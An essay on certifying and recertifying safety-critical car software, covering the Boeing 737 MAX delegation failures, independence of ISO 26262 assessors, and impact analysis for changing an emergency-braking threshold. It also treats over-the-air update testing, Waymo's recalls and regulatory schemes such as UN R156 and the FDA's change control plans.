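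The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, with much help from Boeing. Congress requires the FAA to delegate part of its certification work to manufacturers. According to AirInsight, Boeing employees who serve as authorised representatives check on the FAA's behalf that designs meet its requirements. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) examines how this delegation worked, drawing on an 18-month investigation and about 600,000 pages of records.

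The House Transportation Committee found several cases in which authorised representatives did not pass on important information. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but not with the FAA, and that these concerns did not change the design enough. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the outcome "catastrophic". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* notes that federal guidelines assume a response time of four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test result and had no legal duty to do so.

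These inspectors nominally worked for the FAA, but they were poorly placed to act independently because Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. ISO 26262 permits a comparable arrangement, since an assessor from another department can satisfy I3 even for ASIL D. A carmaker that uses an internal assessor should let them report to the board without going through the project, and protect their career afterwards. An external assessor can ask whether anyone has ever reported to the board this way.

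Boeing also had a warning in an internal survey from November 2016, which Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, later cited. Of the authorised representatives who replied, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Without figures from other manufacturers, nobody can say whether these percentages were unusual, and a survey cannot trace a problem to a particular sensor. But Boeing had asked the right people a specific question, and their answers should have prompted a closer look at their work.

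The FAA's own independence was also in doubt. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) quotes the finding that FAA managers overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". A regulator's managers can overrule its engineers even when the engineers are right.

Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft in less than five months were clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed system. DeFazio told Good Morning America that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". The crashes alone prove only that compliance did not guarantee safety, and no certification system offers that guarantee. Better evidence of a flawed system is that the rules allowed software to act on one sensor and let the manufacturer withhold an alarming test result. The committee's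 Democratic majority staff wrote the report while Congress was debating reform, so its political conclusions deserve more caution than its account of the sensors, which draws on the official accident investigations.

### Can anyone certify a culture?

Sceptics have two objections. The first is that an outsider cannot certify culture. An assessor sees a company for a week, and everyone there knows they are being assessed. A takeover, a new director or a tighter launch date can change people's habits within a month, while the certificate remains valid for years.

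Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), believes it can judge culture. Its *Features of a positive safety culture* defines culture as "the way we do things around here" and describes building a good one as sustained work. ORR uses a maturity model to understand the culture of the companies it oversees. But unlike a private assessor with a one-week contract, ORR can return as often as it likes. A certificate can more safely state what the assessor found on a given date, such as that the team had justified 28 of 30 sampled closures, than judge the culture itself. Readers can then decide how much to infer about culture from that finding.

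The other objection is that the companies under assessment choose and pay their assessors. An assessment firm that rejects too many products may lose customers to a more lenient competitor. It may also have helped to prepare the work it judges. DNV's *Automotive functional safety assessment (ISO 26262)*, for example, offers process evaluation, gap analysis and independent confirmation measures in one service. This does not mean that DNV's assessors are lenient, but an assessor will find it awkward to report a gap that their own firm missed in an earlier analysis.

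Defenders of the system point first to accreditation, in which a national body checks whether a certification company is competent and impartial. The standard for companies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, forbids them from selling consultancy on such systems. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an ISO 26262 assessment does not have to come from an accredited firm. The accreditor also looks mainly at how the certifier works, so its approval is process evidence, like the evidence the certifier itself collects.

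Liability should make assessors careful, since a careless approval can cost them far more than their fee. But it did not prevent the collapse of a mining dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, which killed about 270 people in January 2019. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary had declared the dam stable a few months before, and Brazilian prosecutors later charged several of its employees. When accidents are rare, liability is a more distant and uncertain prospect than the next contract. It can also be hard to trace a crash to one software fault, as the Toyota case showed.

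Regulators do not depend on the manufacturer's fees and can demand documents that a private assessor never sees. This is the best of the three replies, provided that regulators use their powers. At the time of the Tempe crash, NHTSA only invited developers of self-driving cars to submit a safety self-assessment, and it did not approve the ones it received. The NTSB recommended making submission compulsory for companies that test on public roads, and NHTSA (2020) replied to this and other recommendations the following March. Cruise's regulators had considerable powers but still lost time because the company did not tell them what had happened.

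The critics are right about the incentive, but replacing outside assessors with employees would not remove it, since an employee who reports bad news risks a career while an outside firm risks only one client. A carmaker can weaken the incentive whichever kind of assessor it uses. Its board, rather than the project manager, can choose the assessor and fix the fee in advance. The contract can let the assessor see any record and speak to any engineer alone. It can also require the company to show the full report, including the rejected drafts of the conditions, to any authority that asks.

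## Keeping certification valid when engineers change the code

Assessors can judge only the release they are given, and engineers have usually begun the next one before the report arrives. A software certificate therefore applies to a baseline, a fixed and identified version of everything the result depends on. For release 4.2 of the example stack, the baseline includes the source code, the compiler and its settings, the calibration data, the detector's weights file, the tests and their data, the documents and the type of processor in the car.

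Under ISO 26262, a team must be able to return to any baseline. According to SemiWiki, a site about chip design, the standard requires that work products and the conditions of their creation can be "reproduced in a controlled manner at any time". If a driver reports false braking years after a release, engineers may need to rebuild that release exactly, which they can't do without the original compiler. Recall notices also identify software by its release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers the fifth-generation driving software of Waymo, the robotaxi company, "prior to the 11/7/2024 driverless software release".

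When the team ships release 4.3, the product certificate for 4.2 remains accurate, but new cars no longer run that software. To extend the certificate to 4.3, the team has to show which of the old evidence still holds and replace the rest. A process certificate lasts longer because it covers how the team handles changes.

### Raising the braking threshold from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds

iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles* lists the steps for making a change under Part 8 of ISO 26262 as request, analysis, evaluation, implementation and documentation. For example, an engineer proposes raising the threshold in the full-braking requirement from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds, which changes one number in one line of code. At 0.9 seconds, the example car hits a pedestrian at about 24 km/h when it brakes from 50 km/h. By the same stopping formula, 1.1 seconds is enough for the car to stop from speeds up to about 52 km/h.

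The engineer starts with a change request that gives the reason for the change and the release it concerns. Eclipse S-CORE's *Process Requirements* also requires fields for the affected work products and the effects on safety and security. An engineer in a hurry might enter "one constant, no effect on safety".

The impact analysis should correct that entry. Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) explain in *Safety Factories* that safety standards require the analysis to describe the type of change, the work products affected and the potential effect on functional safety. Here the danger is in the 0.2 seconds between the old and new thresholds. For example, the car might come up behind a lorry at 120 km/h while the lorry is doing 84 km/h. The driver waits until the gap is 10 metres before pulling out to overtake. The closing speed is 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 1.0 second. Release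 4.2 would do nothing. With the new threshold, the car would brake fully on a motorway, perhaps with another car close behind. The radar check would not prevent this because the lorry is really there.

Because of this, the team has to reassess the hazard it rated ASIL C. The rating doesn't change, since the driver behind is in the same danger as before. But the safety goal is "no full braking without an obstacle", and braking for the lorry does not violate it, so the team has to reword the goal, for example to "no full braking unless a collision is imminent", and then check every requirement derived from it. The software would also be working as specified, so the team has to repeat part of its ISO 21448 analysis.

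Old recordings can show how often the problem would arise. Suppose the team replays 20,000 hours of driving and finds 14 occasions, all above 60 km/h, when the time to collision fell to between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds and the driver easily avoided the obstacle.

The people with authority over the release then accept, reject or postpone the change. With these findings, they could reasonably accept the new threshold below 60 km/h and keep the old one above it. The code becomes:

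```rust
let limit_ms = if own_speed_kmh < 60 { 1100 } else { 900 };
if confirmed && ttc_ms < limit_ms && !driver_override {
    request_full_braking();
}
```

The braking decision now depends directly on the car's own speed. If the speed signal stuck at zero, the software would use the longer threshold on the motorway, so the team must check that its existing plausibility tests would catch this. The complete list of rework is long for such a small edit:

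| Work product or test | What the team has to do |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and safety goals | Add late lane changes; reword the goal on false braking |
| Software requirement SSR-031 | State both thresholds and the speed limit between them |
| Unit design and code | Change and review both |
| Four logic tests | Run again at speeds below and above 60 km/h |
| Boundary tests | Replace with 1,099 and 1,100 ms at 50 km/h, and 899 and 900 ms at 100 km/h; add 1,000 ms at 59 and 60 km/h |
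| Timing test | Run again on the car's processor |
| Tests for false braking | Run all of them again, with late lane changes added |
| Stopping tests in the car | Run again, including those for type approval |
| Safety case | Revise the claims about stopping distance and false braking |

One of the old boundary tests should now fail. It expects no braking at a time to collision of 900 ms, but the new requirement calls for braking at that point at town speeds. The engineer has to derive the new expected result from the requirement.

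After a change, the team can sort the claims in the safety case into valid, invalid and uncertain, as *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes. The claim that 0.9 seconds leaves enough room to stop was already false above 39 km/h, and the team can now replace it with one that holds up to 52 km/h. The claim that the command goes out within 100 ms is uncertain until someone repeats the timing test. It is still valid to claim that an obstacle is really there when the software confirms one. Abeywickrama and colleagues demonstrated only the design stage of their method, in a scenario with an inspection robot in a nuclear store, so using it after a real update is still a proposal.

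After a change, engineers also need to work out which trouble-free hours in service still count as evidence. Five years without a false stop at 0.9 seconds are weak evidence of how the software will behave at 1.1 seconds, because it never had to make a decision between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds.

Once the results are available, an independent reviewer checks the revised safety case and the team freezes everything as the baseline for release 4.3. Cârlan and colleagues note that in railways and aerospace, every release whose changes affect the safety case requires an independent assessment first.

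### A renamed variable, a new compiler and a retrained detector

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to the amount of rework. Three other changes to the example stack show this:

| Change | Source lines changed | Evidence that survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variable | 40 | All test results, if the compiled program is identical | Code review, MISRA check, links that use the old name |
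| New compiler release | None | Hazard analysis, requirements, design, reviews of the source code | Compiler qualification, all tests on the car's processor, timing and stack use |
| Retrained detector | None | Code reviews and MISRA report | Detector results for every condition, tests for false braking, the argument built on them |

For the renamed variable, the team can compile the code before and after the edit and compare the two programs byte by byte. If they match, the cars will behave as before. If they differ, the engineer may have chosen a name already used nearby, so some lines now use the wrong variable. The comparison works only if compiling the same code twice gives identical files, which some build systems prevent by inserting the date.

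A compiler upgrade can change every instruction in the program. It might make the braking decision faster on average but slower in the worst case, so the old timing results are no longer valid. Teams sometimes overlook this change because it doesn't appear in the source code's history.

The retrained detector needs the most caution. Suppose engineers add night-time images to the training data, and the detector then misses 30 of 500 pedestrians in dark clothing, down from 62, but 57 of 9,500 in daylight, up from 38. Total misses fall from 100 to 87, while the daytime miss rate rises by half. The team has to look at the two groups separately, not just the overall miss rate, to decide whether that rise is acceptable. It also needs a fresh test set if it has already tested earlier versions on the old one.

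Software can need an impact analysis even when nobody has changed it. According to Synopsys' *Change Management with Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP and SoC Development*, ISO 26262 also requires one when a team reuses an existing element, and the analysis must consider where the element will operate. If the carmaker puts release 4.3 into a van that brakes at only 6 m/s², stopping from 50 km/h requires a threshold of 1.46 seconds. With the threshold left unchanged, the van would hit a pedestrian for whom the family car would have stopped in time.

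### Safety documents kept as code

Teams that release software every few weeks have little time to go through all these effects by hand. A survey that Abeywickrama and colleagues cite found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and error-prone. It also found that impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic, so teams redo work that was still valid.

*Safety Factories* proposes automating much of it. Cârlan, who works for TÜV SÜD, wrote the paper with Ratiu of CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, and Wagner of Edge Case, which sells safety-case software. They start from how modern teams build ordinary software, with everything in one repository, a named author and reviewer for each change, and an automated pipeline. Safety engineers, by contrast, often keep hazard analyses, requirements and safety cases in separate tools and compare them by hand.

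In a safety factory, the hazard analysis and the safety case would be structured files stored beside the code. Each fact would appear only once, and the pipeline would generate any document that uses it. The files would record which tests, requirements and lines of code each claim depends on, so a tool could list everything a change affects. After each edit, a "safety build" would check that the argument still holds. Assessors would query the live files instead of reading PDFs.

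The example stack shows what such a build could catch. The team could write the stopping calculation as a check:

threshold ≥ command delay + brake delay + speed / (2 × deceleration)

At 50 km/h, with 0.1 seconds for the command, 0.2 seconds for brake pressure to build up and a deceleration of 9 m/s², the right-hand side is 1.07 seconds and the new threshold passes. Months later, the brake supplier reports that pressure takes 0.25 seconds to build up. Someone enters the new figure, the right-hand side rises to 1.12 seconds and the build fails, although nobody has changed the AEB code. Most companies today would catch this only if an engineer remembered the calculation.

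Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that their two-page manifesto leaves several problems open. The links between work products must be detailed enough to find everything a change affects, but not so detailed that the tool flags half the project. If the tool flags 200 items after each edit and 195 are unaffected, engineers will soon approve the list without reading it. If a link is missing, the tool reports nothing and everyone assumes the change is harmless. There would have been no link from the threshold to the late lane change, because nobody had considered that situation before.

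Another difficulty is that some claims have no evidence yet during development, and a build that failed every day because of them would be useless. Cârlan and colleagues suggest tolerating such gaps temporarily and keeping them visible. Without an expiry date on each gap, though, awkward hazards could stay on the list indefinitely, much like the "open" entries in the Nimrod safety case. Cârlan and colleagues also suggest that independent assessors might help choose the checks, which would be useful but would leave the assessors judging a system they helped design.

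A build can check that a test passed and that a number is within its limit, but not whether the argument is convincing. It can't run the braking tests that need a real car and a track. The pipeline can also let errors through, so the team would have to assess its confidence level as it would a compiler's.

The industry is still working on the central step, identifying which safety evidence remains valid after a software change and which tests a team must repeat. *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (idw, 2 December 2026) describes a new German research project, Mod2SDV, whose goals include automating this step.

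### Choosing tests for over-the-air updates

Carmakers now send many updates over the air, by mobile network or Wi-Fi, and faulty updates can reach cars the same way. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Jeep update that caused vehicles to lose drive power. Repeating every test before each update would be safest, but there may be many combinations to test because one release may run in many car models and owners may skip some updates.

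Bombarda and colleagues, some of whom work at General Motors, developed a method called CRISP for choosing which tests to repeat. It uses the margin by which the old software passed each test. If cruise control must stay at least 20 metres behind the car ahead and the closest it came was 25 metres, the margin is 5 metres. CRISP runs the tests with the smallest margins first. To save more time, it compares the margins of different vehicles in the same driving scenario. If the margins differ by less than a threshold the engineer sets, CRISP runs only the vehicle with the smallest margin and assumes the result holds for the others.

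They tried it in simulation with seven vehicles, from a city car to a pickup truck, in 22 driving scenarios. The functions were adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, and lane keeping. Leaving out some unsuitable combinations gave 224 test cases, all of which the original software passed. The researchers then made five updates, each of which broke something. The table shows how many tests failed after each update, and how many of those failures CRISP missed at the setting that skipped the most tests, calculated from the percentages in the paper:

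| Update | Function | Failing tests | Missed by CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 10% of braking force available | Cruise control | 46 of 133 | 7 |
| Following distance cut from 20 to 10 metres, with gentler maximum braking | Cruise control | 23 of 133 | 1 |
| Only 10% of steering available | Lane keeping | 33 of 91 | 6 |
| Controller plans 7 steps ahead instead of 30 | Lane keeping | 25 of 91 | 17 |
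| Signal for upcoming curves reduced to a tenth | Lane keeping | 7 of 91 | 0 |

With more cautious settings, CRISP missed no failures for the two cruise-control updates and still saved time. For lane keeping, Bombarda and colleagues found no useful setting that preserved failure detection across the updates. The seven vehicles behaved too differently in bends for one to represent the others.

The largest savings were about 4 of 15 hours (about 26%) for cruise control and 3 of 9.5 hours (about 30%) for lane keeping. The percentages are a better guide than the hours, because the paper also gives 59 hours for the whole set of tests, which doesn't fit these figures.

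Detection is also somewhat less complete than it appears in the table, because a skipped test counted as a detected failure if the vehicle tested in its place failed. Still, CRISP found some failures after every update, and a single failure should be enough to stop a release. The greater danger is that engineers could repair the 8 failures they know about in the fourth update, run the same selection again, and let the other 17 reach customers. It would be safer to use a method like CRISP for quick feedback during development and to run every test before release.

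The update to the following distance most resembles the AEB threshold change, because both alter the quantity that determines when the car reacts. CRISP needed nine tests to find the first failure after the following-distance update, while random order needed 2.8 on average. Margins from the old software are less informative when an update changes what counts as critical.

For the AEB threshold, old margins can still be useful if the team measures them as time to collision. For every test in which the car should not brake, the team can look up the lowest time to collision. A test that reached 1.05 seconds passed with 0.15 seconds to spare under the old threshold and will fail at town speeds under the new one.

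The number of combinations remains a problem whatever the method. Bombarda and colleagues' five updates give three versions of cruise control and four of lane keeping, so 12 combinations could be on the road at once. The number of safety cases grows in the same way. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, propose writing one safety case for a whole family of products, with each part labelled by the products it applies to. After a change, their tool can identify which parts are out of date and for which products. They tried it on a family of medical devices. A carmaker can also reduce the number of combinations by making safety updates compulsory and installing their parts together.

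### Red Hat's continuously certified Linux

The operating system in the example stack changes even when the AEB team changes nothing, because its supplier has to fix security flaws. Traditional certification is poorly suited to such changes. According to Red Hat's *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux*, certifying a complete automotive operating system can take three to five years, and certifying a small change can take most of another year. Red Hat sells the alternative, so it has an interest in making traditional certification look slow. But if its figure for small changes is right, a supplier that issues a patch every three months would have two or three more waiting by the time the first was certified.

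In May 2025, Red Hat announced that exida had certified its In-Vehicle Operating System to ISO 26262 for uses up to ASIL B, as a safety element out of context. The certificate covers specific parts of Linux on specific hardware, beginning with a Renesas processor. Red Hat says the covered parts include the kernel's memory management, process scheduling, file systems, networking and device drivers, as well as selected functions from the standard C library. The certificate also covers running safety-related and ordinary programs on the same kernel.

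The certificate applies only if customers use the packages that Red Hat has built and signed, rather than compiling the system themselves, and build safety-critical programs with Red Hat's qualified compiler. It would not cover an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system whose engineers had changed one line of the kernel to speed up the camera.

According to Francis Chow, who heads the product, Red Hat plans maintenance patches every quarter, minor releases every year and major releases every three years (Murrali, 2025, *Red Hat's Safety-Certified OS, Strategic Ecosystem Drive SDV Revolution*). Before each release, its engineers repeat safety checks on each reference platform. Red Hat's *Continuous certification for safety-critical applications* explains that many of these steps are automated and that the company expects recertification to take "only a fraction" of the usual time. A list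 of the dates on which each release shipped and exida certified it would be better evidence than this expectation.

Red Hat says it worked with exida to both develop and validate the new approach, so exida's independence as an assessor is open to question. Working with an outside expert probably improved the method, but a carmaker might want someone else to review it.

The car stores two copies of its operating system. An update goes into the idle copy, and if the car fails to start properly from it, the car returns to the old one. This protects against a failed installation, but if the operating system goes back to its previous version and the automatic emergency braking (AEB) software does not, the car runs a combination that nobody may have tested. The AEB program should check the operating system's version at start-up and switch itself off, with a warning to the driver, if the combination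 is not on its approved list.

Red Hat leaves certification of the complete car to the carmaker. For every quarterly patch, the AEB team still has to read the changes to the conditions of use, repeat its timing tests and confirm that the detector runs as before.

### Type approval before an update, recall after it

In countries with type approval, UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a software update management system, a set of procedures for identifying the software in each vehicle, checking whether an update suits that vehicle and recording what changed. The approval authority or its test organisation audits these procedures and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. Manufacturers must also protect updates from tampering, tell owners what an update does and make sure a failed installation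 leaves the car in a safe state.

For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything the authority approved. Changing the AEB threshold clearly does, because Regulation No. 152 sets tests for when and how hard the car brakes, so the manufacturer must report the change. The authority can extend the existing approval on the documents alone if it expects no adverse effect, or ask for new tests first. An identification number for the approved software lets an inspector check which version a car contains. Reporting the change gives the authority a chance to object before the update reaches the road, but its tests cover far fewer situations than the team's own and might never include the late lane change behind the lorry.

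Under American law, a manufacturer can send out the new threshold without prior approval, as soon as it is satisfied that the car still meets the federal standards. If it later decides that the software has a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair the cars free of charge. This counts as a recall even if the repair is an over-the-air update that every car already has. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), for example, records Waymo's recall of software that could let a car drive on while a school bus still had its red lights flashing. Waymo reported that all the affected cars had already received the update.

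Waymo's recalls in November 2026 show how hard it can be to tell whether an update has worked. The company filed two on 19 November, covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had fixed this problem before it filed, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The other concerned cars entering closed freeway lanes, a problem that had no permanent fix by the end of the month.

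Waymo had already tried to fix a similar problem in June, when it recalled 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed (NHTSA, 2026). The remedy was a software update to detect and avoid such zones (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). Eight more incidents with closed lanes occurred between 1 October and 6 November, and Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to them. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones a few days later. California then banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

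Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. By the same arithmetic as for test driving, Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that the November update had reduced the rate at all, assuming the cars drove on freeways as much as before. The new incidents came after three days. Taking the cars off the freeway was the right response, because it worked at once and did not depend on another untested update.

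The website The Machine Record reports that NHTSA also began an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the school-bus update worked, and that most of the incidents the agency knows of happened after the update. Nearly a year has passed since the update, so the count alone does not establish that it made no difference. The count does show that the problem continued after the recall was formally complete.

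Advance approval might not have prevented any of this. An official could have watched a Waymo car avoid ten staged construction zones in June and approved the update, and the cars might still have failed at an unusual arrangement of cones in October. Under either system, it would help to require the manufacturer to say, before the update, what result in service would show that the update has failed.

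### Approving a plan of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has such a rule for some medical devices. Like the pedestrian detector, software that finds tumours in scans improves with retraining, but a full review of every new version would take months. Since a law change in December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

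In its guidance for devices with AI, the FDA asks manufacturers for a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The second part has to include the criteria that a new version must meet. If a version fails them or goes beyond the plan, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

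A plan for the example detector could allow engineers to retrain the same network with more night-time images, provided they use a fresh test set each time and do not release the detector if its miss rate in any listed condition rises by more than 0.1 percentage points. The retrained detector described above would fail, because its daytime miss rate rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. Under an ordinary procedure, a team might persuade itself, and then the authority, that the improvement at night justified the higher daytime miss rate. Setting the limit before anyone knows the result makes this much harder.

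UN Regulation No. 156 has no equivalent of the FDA's plan, and adding one would not be simple. The threshold change would be a poor candidate for such a plan because its main danger came from a situation nobody had listed. Authorities would also need staff who can judge whether a test set is good enough. For repeated changes of one well-understood kind, such as retraining, the FDA's approach still seems better than reviewing every change in full or reviewing none.

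### Monitoring cars in service

All of these arrangements depend on finding out what the software does on the road. For AEB, the team can save images of suspected false and missed braking and count how often drivers override the brakes. Workshop reports and complaints add cases that the sensors missed. Each record needs the software version so that the team can tell whether a problem began with release 4.3.

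A team can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. Suppose cars with release 4.2 brake needlessly once in a million kilometres, and the first 10,000 cars with release 4.3 each drive 40 kilometres a day. Together they cover 2.8 million kilometres in a week. If release 4.3 has doubled the rate, the team should expect about 5.6 needless stops in that week instead of 2.8. But even at the old rate, six or more would occur in about one week in 15. After 30 days, the team should expect 24 stops instead of 12, and the old rate would produce 24 or more in fewer than one in 500 such periods. The team should therefore wait a month before updating the other cars.

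The team can learn something about the new threshold without risking false braking by first running it silently. The cars record when they would have braked under the new threshold, while the old one still controls the brakes. The silent program is also a change to the software, so the team must show that it cannot interfere with the program that controls the brakes.

Somebody also has to act on the data. According to Neowin, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April to review an event of 11 April and five others. The recall report followed on 12 June, two months after the 11 April event. Unlike most carmakers, Waymo owns its cars and can withdraw or update all of them at once. An ordinary carmaker may have to persuade a million owners to install an update, and should track how many still drive with the old baseline.

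### How a certification lapses unnoticed

Few teams decide to abandon their certified baseline. They usually drift away from it through changes that each seem reasonable.

Emergency fixes are the most obvious reason that impact analyses go unfinished. An engineer may repair a fault overnight and plan to do the analysis the following week, but another emergency can then delay it. Forbidding urgent repairs would be dangerous, so a team needs a fast procedure with a smaller set of compulsory tests and a deadline for the full analysis. If the team misses the deadline, it should go back to the last fully assessed release or restrict the function. An assessor can count the overdue analyses in a few minutes.

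Small changes can also add up. In release 4.2, the braking command takes at most 47 ms, and its limit is 100 ms. If 30 later changes each add 2 ms, the total reaches 107 ms, which exceeds the limit. Yet engineers can truthfully write "negligible effect on timing" for every change if each impact analysis compares the new version only with the one before. Every few releases, someone should compare the current software with the baseline the assessor examined.

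Some changes bypass the change procedure because they don't appear as edits to the source code. For example, a build server may install a new compiler automatically, a colleague may relax a setting in the MISRA checker, or a calibration engineer may adjust the braking threshold for one market. Keeping the tools' versions and settings in the same repository as the code makes such changes visible.

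The loss of experts is harder to detect because the team still completes the paperwork. The experts' successors can follow every link from the threshold to its tests and still not think of a driver who pulls out late behind a lorry. A manager can check for this by giving the current team an old change request without its original analysis, then comparing the effects they list with those in the analysis. If they miss important ones, the company needs to bring in people with more experience before it approves the next change to that part of the code.

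The simplest check is for an assessor to read the version numbers of the automatic emergency braking software, the operating system and the detector's weights from a car at the end of the production line and compare them with the certificate. If any differ, the team should be able to produce an impact analysis for every change made since the certified version.
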